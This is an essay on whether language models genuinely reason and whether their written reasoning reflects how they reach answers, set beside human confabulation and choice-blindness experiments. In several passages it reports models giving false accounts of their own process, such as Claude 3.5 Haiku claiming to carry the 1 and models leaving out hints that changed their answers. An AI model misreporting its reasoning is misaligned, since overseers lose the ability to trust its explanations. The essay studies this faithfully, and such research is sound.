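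In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train for *observable* faithfulness, which requires a model's written steps to be valid, supported by evidence and consistent with its answer. They distinguish this from *causal* faithfulness, which requires the steps to reflect the computation behind the answer. A model that improved only in observable faithfulness would write better arguments, but could still reach its answers without using them.

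### Do the steps work through their meaning?

If a model's answer changes whenever we remove its written steps, the model evidently needs the text, but the words may not help it in the way they would help a reader. A shepherd who counts sheep by dropping a pebble into his pocket for each one depends on the pebbles for his total, but a stranger who found them would learn nothing about sheep. Mosh Levy and colleagues (2025), whose view Du and colleagues describe, suggest treating written reasoning similarly, as an "externalized computational state". The text stores information the model needs for its next steps, and that information may not be what the sentences say.

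The text a model writes before its answer can be necessary even if it has no meaning. Rows of dots didn't help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but it had never learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to use rows of dots to solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The models needed special training to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models do much of their work independently of what their words mean. In principle, though, a model could write sentences that make sense and use them only as these models used the dots.

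An answer can also change because the intervention disrupted the model. Replacing the written reasoning with a row of dots gives the model unusual input, and a worse answer may show only that the model handles such input badly, not that it had been using the reasoning.

A more informative test is therefore to change a step's meaning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. With *forty* more minutes remaining after 9.00, the model should answer 9.40, and with *ten*, it should answer 9.10. Rewording the step without changing its meaning should not change the answer. In the Huhulian example, the model partly passed this test, because it turned the altered 20 per cent into 6 per cent, as the arithmetic requires. Lanham and colleagues' rewording experiment is also some evidence that meaning mattered, at least where the steps had improved accuracy.

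Even then, the model might just copy the last number it wrote. To check this, we could change an early step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If we change the first line to say that twenty minutes bring the time to 9.05, a model that uses the line the way a reader does should add the remaining thirty minutes and answer 9.35, a time that appears in neither the question nor the altered step.

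## How can reasoning be judged when the stated account may be false?

Researchers can change a step in a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can edit a person's thoughts like this, so we usually rely on people's own accounts of how they reached a conclusion. Psychologists have found that these accounts are often wrong, but few would conclude from this that people can't reason.

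### What people leave out of their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

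In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

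People can also misreport how they solved a problem. In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a weight twirled on a cord, a hint that Maier had found to be useless. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

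Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their decisions by judging which causes seem plausible, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant in four ways. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each fact had affected each judgement, while outsiders who hadn't seen the application predicted the effects. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

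| Judgement | Match between readers' reports and actual effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence, and they made much the same mistakes on the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

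Each of these figures is based on only five facts and on averages for whole groups, so it can't show whether any particular reader was right. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied that the stockings' position affected their choice because admitting it would have sounded silly.

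*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that people in the stocking experiment were asked what caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. Someone could correctly report comparing the pairs and finding the last one softest, without knowing that its position had made it seem softer. That is a fair defence of introspection, but the person's account would still mislead anyone who wanted to know the reason for the choice.

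### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking experiment also can't identify which people's choices depended on position, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals giving a false account. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

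People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases (13 per cent), and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Explanations of the swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of the unswapped ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. If the person meant it, this was a *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of why one did or thought something. Other explanations fitted only the original face.

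Forgetting alone doesn't explain why people accept the swap. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), the experimenters altered people's ratings, and most people could still reproduce their original rating, whether or not they had noticed the change.

People in choice-blindness experiments may also have noticed more than they said. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested 64 people on a computer and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. People's pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap, and the researchers concluded that people often notice and keep quiet. If so, some of the explanations people gave for swapped choices were pretence rather than confabulation. The pupil response alone is weak evidence, since pupils might react to a surprise the person isn't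 aware of. People's later statements that they had noticed swaps without reporting them are better evidence, although learning about the trick may have made some of them think so.

The experiment shows how easily a person can give convincing reasons that played no part in a choice. It can't show how often people misdescribe ordinary choices, even if every explanation was sincere, because the card trick made their explanations false by changing what they had to explain.

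### When people's reports are accurate

People's reports are more accurate when they describe what they were deliberately comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards people said how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

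About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Only 40 per cent of these people weighed all the attributes and added them up, as older studies had assumed everyone does. Those studies may therefore have marked accurate reports as wrong.

People described how they made their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so their reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. The two sets of results are compatible, because every attribute was on the screen and the researchers asked about each one, whereas few people would think of a stocking's position as a reason to buy it. People seem to know fairly well what they are weighing up, but much less well what else affects them. Likewise, models often leave out hints that changed their answers, but a model that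 does so could still be describing its arithmetic correctly.

### Four combinations of process and account

Someone can reason well and describe it badly, or describe a mere association perfectly.

| | The account is true | The account is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A farmhand works out from tyre tracks that the vet has come, and says so | He works it out from the tracks, but later says that he heard her car |
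| Association | Someone says that the smell of lutefisk sickens them because they were once ill after eating it | A student names Tide because of "ocean" and "moon", but says that it is the best-known detergent |

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That explanation was false, so the case belongs in the right-hand column. Whether it belongs in the upper or the lower row depends on whether the method the model actually used counts as reasoning, and the false explanation doesn't help to decide that.

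Answering one of the two questions doesn't settle the other, but it can provide evidence about it. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps, those steps probably reveal more about how it solved the problem. Some accounts of inference also limit how wrong a reasoner can be about their own reasons. For example, someone who could never find out their real reasons wouldn't fit Boghossian's account well.

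The cow dog has no place in this table. If an animal without language reasons, it does so without giving any account at all.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on new cases | The answers aren't all stored | Whether a rule, a resemblance or a shortcut produced them |
| Patterns of error | Which cue or method leads to the mistakes | Whether correct answers arise in the same way |
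| How the skill was acquired | Whether luck and reward were enough to produce it | Whether the learner understood it later |
| Changing an internal state | Whether the answer depends on that state | What the untraced parts do, and whether the state serves as a reason |
| Changing a written step | Whether the answer depends on what the step means | Whether something unwritten also contributed |
| Self-report | What the system can say about itself | Whether it is true, until someone checks |

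According to Melis, psychologists who study animals look for two signs of inference in new cases. One is success on the first attempt, since learning by association is usually gradual. The other is doing better with a cue that is causally connected to the reward than with an arbitrary one. For example, hoofprints at a gate should help the cow dog more than a blue flag the farmer hangs there. But the dog has seen hoofprints near cows all its life, so association could also explain this. To rule that out, the farmer would need a causal cue as unfamiliar to the dog as the flag.

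Studying only a model's wrong solutions can give a misleading idea of how it reaches right ones. When Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems wrongly with its "thinking" mode off, the steps most likely to affect the outcome were those that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invented a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. In its correct solutions, the steps most likely to affect the outcome were those that expressed uncertainty or checked its work.

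Self-reports are most useful when they contain a prediction. Pres and colleagues propose checking a model's descriptions of itself against its behaviour on many inputs. If a description predicts that the model would refuse one request but not another, anyone can test it by making both requests. They also propose training models until description and behaviour agree, but this might change the behaviour to fit the description rather than teach the model to observe itself. A description can also fit the behaviour and be wrong about the process. For example, Claude's claim to have carried the 1 is consistent with every correct sum it produces, even if it added the numbers another way.

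### The cow dog and the timetable

Suppose the cow dog has always fetched the herd from the south field. It has often walked a lane that leads only to the north field, but has never seen cows in the lane or the north field. One morning, it watches the cows leave the south field and disappear up the lane. On another morning, it watches them go up the lane but soon come back. At dusk on both days, the farmer lets the dog out at the house, where separate paths lead to the south field, the lane and the north field. The dog can't see, hear or smell the herd.

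Suppose a model has to find the latest bus that will catch a 9.30 train. Buses leave the village at 8.10, 8.40 and 9.10, and take 35 minutes to reach the station. The answer is 8.40, because that bus arrives at 9.15 and the next one at 9.45. If we add that road works are delaying the buses by 20 minutes, the 8.40 bus arrives at 9.35, so the answer becomes 8.10. If the delay is 10 minutes, it arrives at 9.25 and the answer is still 8.40.

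Each test includes a change that matters and a similar one that doesn't. The cows' return has the same role as the shorter delay.

| Result | The dog | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Favours association | It runs to the south field every time, or to the lane whenever the cows have been there | It answers 8.10 whenever the question mentions road works |
| Favours inference | It runs straight to the north field on the first evening, but to the south field when the cows have come back | It is right about both delays, including with new places and times |
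| Leaves the matter open | It goes to the right field only after many evenings of testing, or it stays at home | It solves the original problem and writes out faultless arithmetic |

A correct first run could be luck. A dog choosing at random among three places has only a 1 in 81 chance of being right four times in a row, but by the fourth evening it might have learned from the first three. The farmer would therefore need to test it in other lanes and fields. Testing a model is easier because researchers can give it hundreds of versions of the problem in separate conversations while its weights stay fixed.

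Even the results that favour inference don't prove it. The dog could be following a chain of associations, in which the cows make it think of the lane and the lane makes it think of the north field. The mornings when the cows return help to test this, because a simple chain would send the dog north then too. But seeing the cows back in the south field might start a stronger association. For the model, researchers could change the internal state that represents the delay and see whether the answer changes as the timetable requires.

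The model's account needs a separate test. Suppose the model gets both delays right and writes that the 8.40 bus will arrive at 9.35. If researchers change the written arrival time to 9.25 and the model then answers 8.40, it probably used that step. If it instead answers 8.10 for every delay and explains that the 8.40 bus would miss the train, it is presenting an association as reasoning.

### Is genuine reasoning a matter of degree?

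Even if the dog and the model do everything in the row that favours inference, whether their reasoning is *genuine* depends on what that word means. On one view, thinking can be genuine reasoning to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how fully its conclusions respond to changes in what supports them, and in how wide a range of cases. Buckner's account leads naturally to this view because he sees no sharp line between association and inference.

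Melis offers it some support with the example of a chimpanzee that guesses which of two cups holds food and then sees that the cup is empty. The chimpanzee can replace its guess just by responding to the evidence, without thinking that the guess was wrong. Melis thinks that people manage their beliefs in a very similar way.

On the other view, genuine reasoning requires taking the premises as reasons for the conclusion. Melis describes a demanding version, which he associates with Matthew Boyle, Christine Korsgaard and Eric Marcus. On this version, the thinker must be able to think of evidence *as* evidence and assess it, and handling more cases can't make up for lacking that ability.

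The two views hardly differ about a farmhand who fetches the cows from pure habit, but they disagree about the dog that runs straight to the north field. If reasoning can be more or less genuine, the dog is reasoning about where the cows are, though less fully than a farmhand who could also explain why the lane matters. If reasoning requires thinking of evidence as evidence, the dog has probably not reasoned at all. Melis's own version of taking does not require reflection, so it is easier to satisfy and might include the dog.

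A model that solves any timetable problem would rank above the dog in range, at least on this subject. On the demanding view, whether it reasons would remain undecided. It may write that the 8.40 bus is no good *because* it arrives too late, as someone who took this as a reason would, but it has learned from a great deal of text in which people write such sentences.

The pocket calculator is a difficult case for the view that reasoning can be more or less genuine. Its answer changes correctly whenever the numbers change, so its reasoning seems at least partly genuine. A defender could reply that the calculator responds to only one kind of change, and accept that its reasoning is genuine to a very slight degree. Anyone who finds even that absurd has a reason to prefer the other view, which can exclude the calculator.

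The experiments on people are a bigger problem for the view that reasoning requires taking premises as reasons. Much of our evidence that other people do this comes from what they tell us, and the students who named Tide also gave reasons that hadn't produced their answers. Someone who holds this view can't accept a farmhand's explanation at face value and dismiss a model's merely because stated reasons are unreliable. They could point out that the farmhand has a brain like their own, which is some evidence that he thinks as they do. Otherwise, they would have to check whether he gives up the conclusion when a premise turns out to be false, and researchers can test a model for that too.
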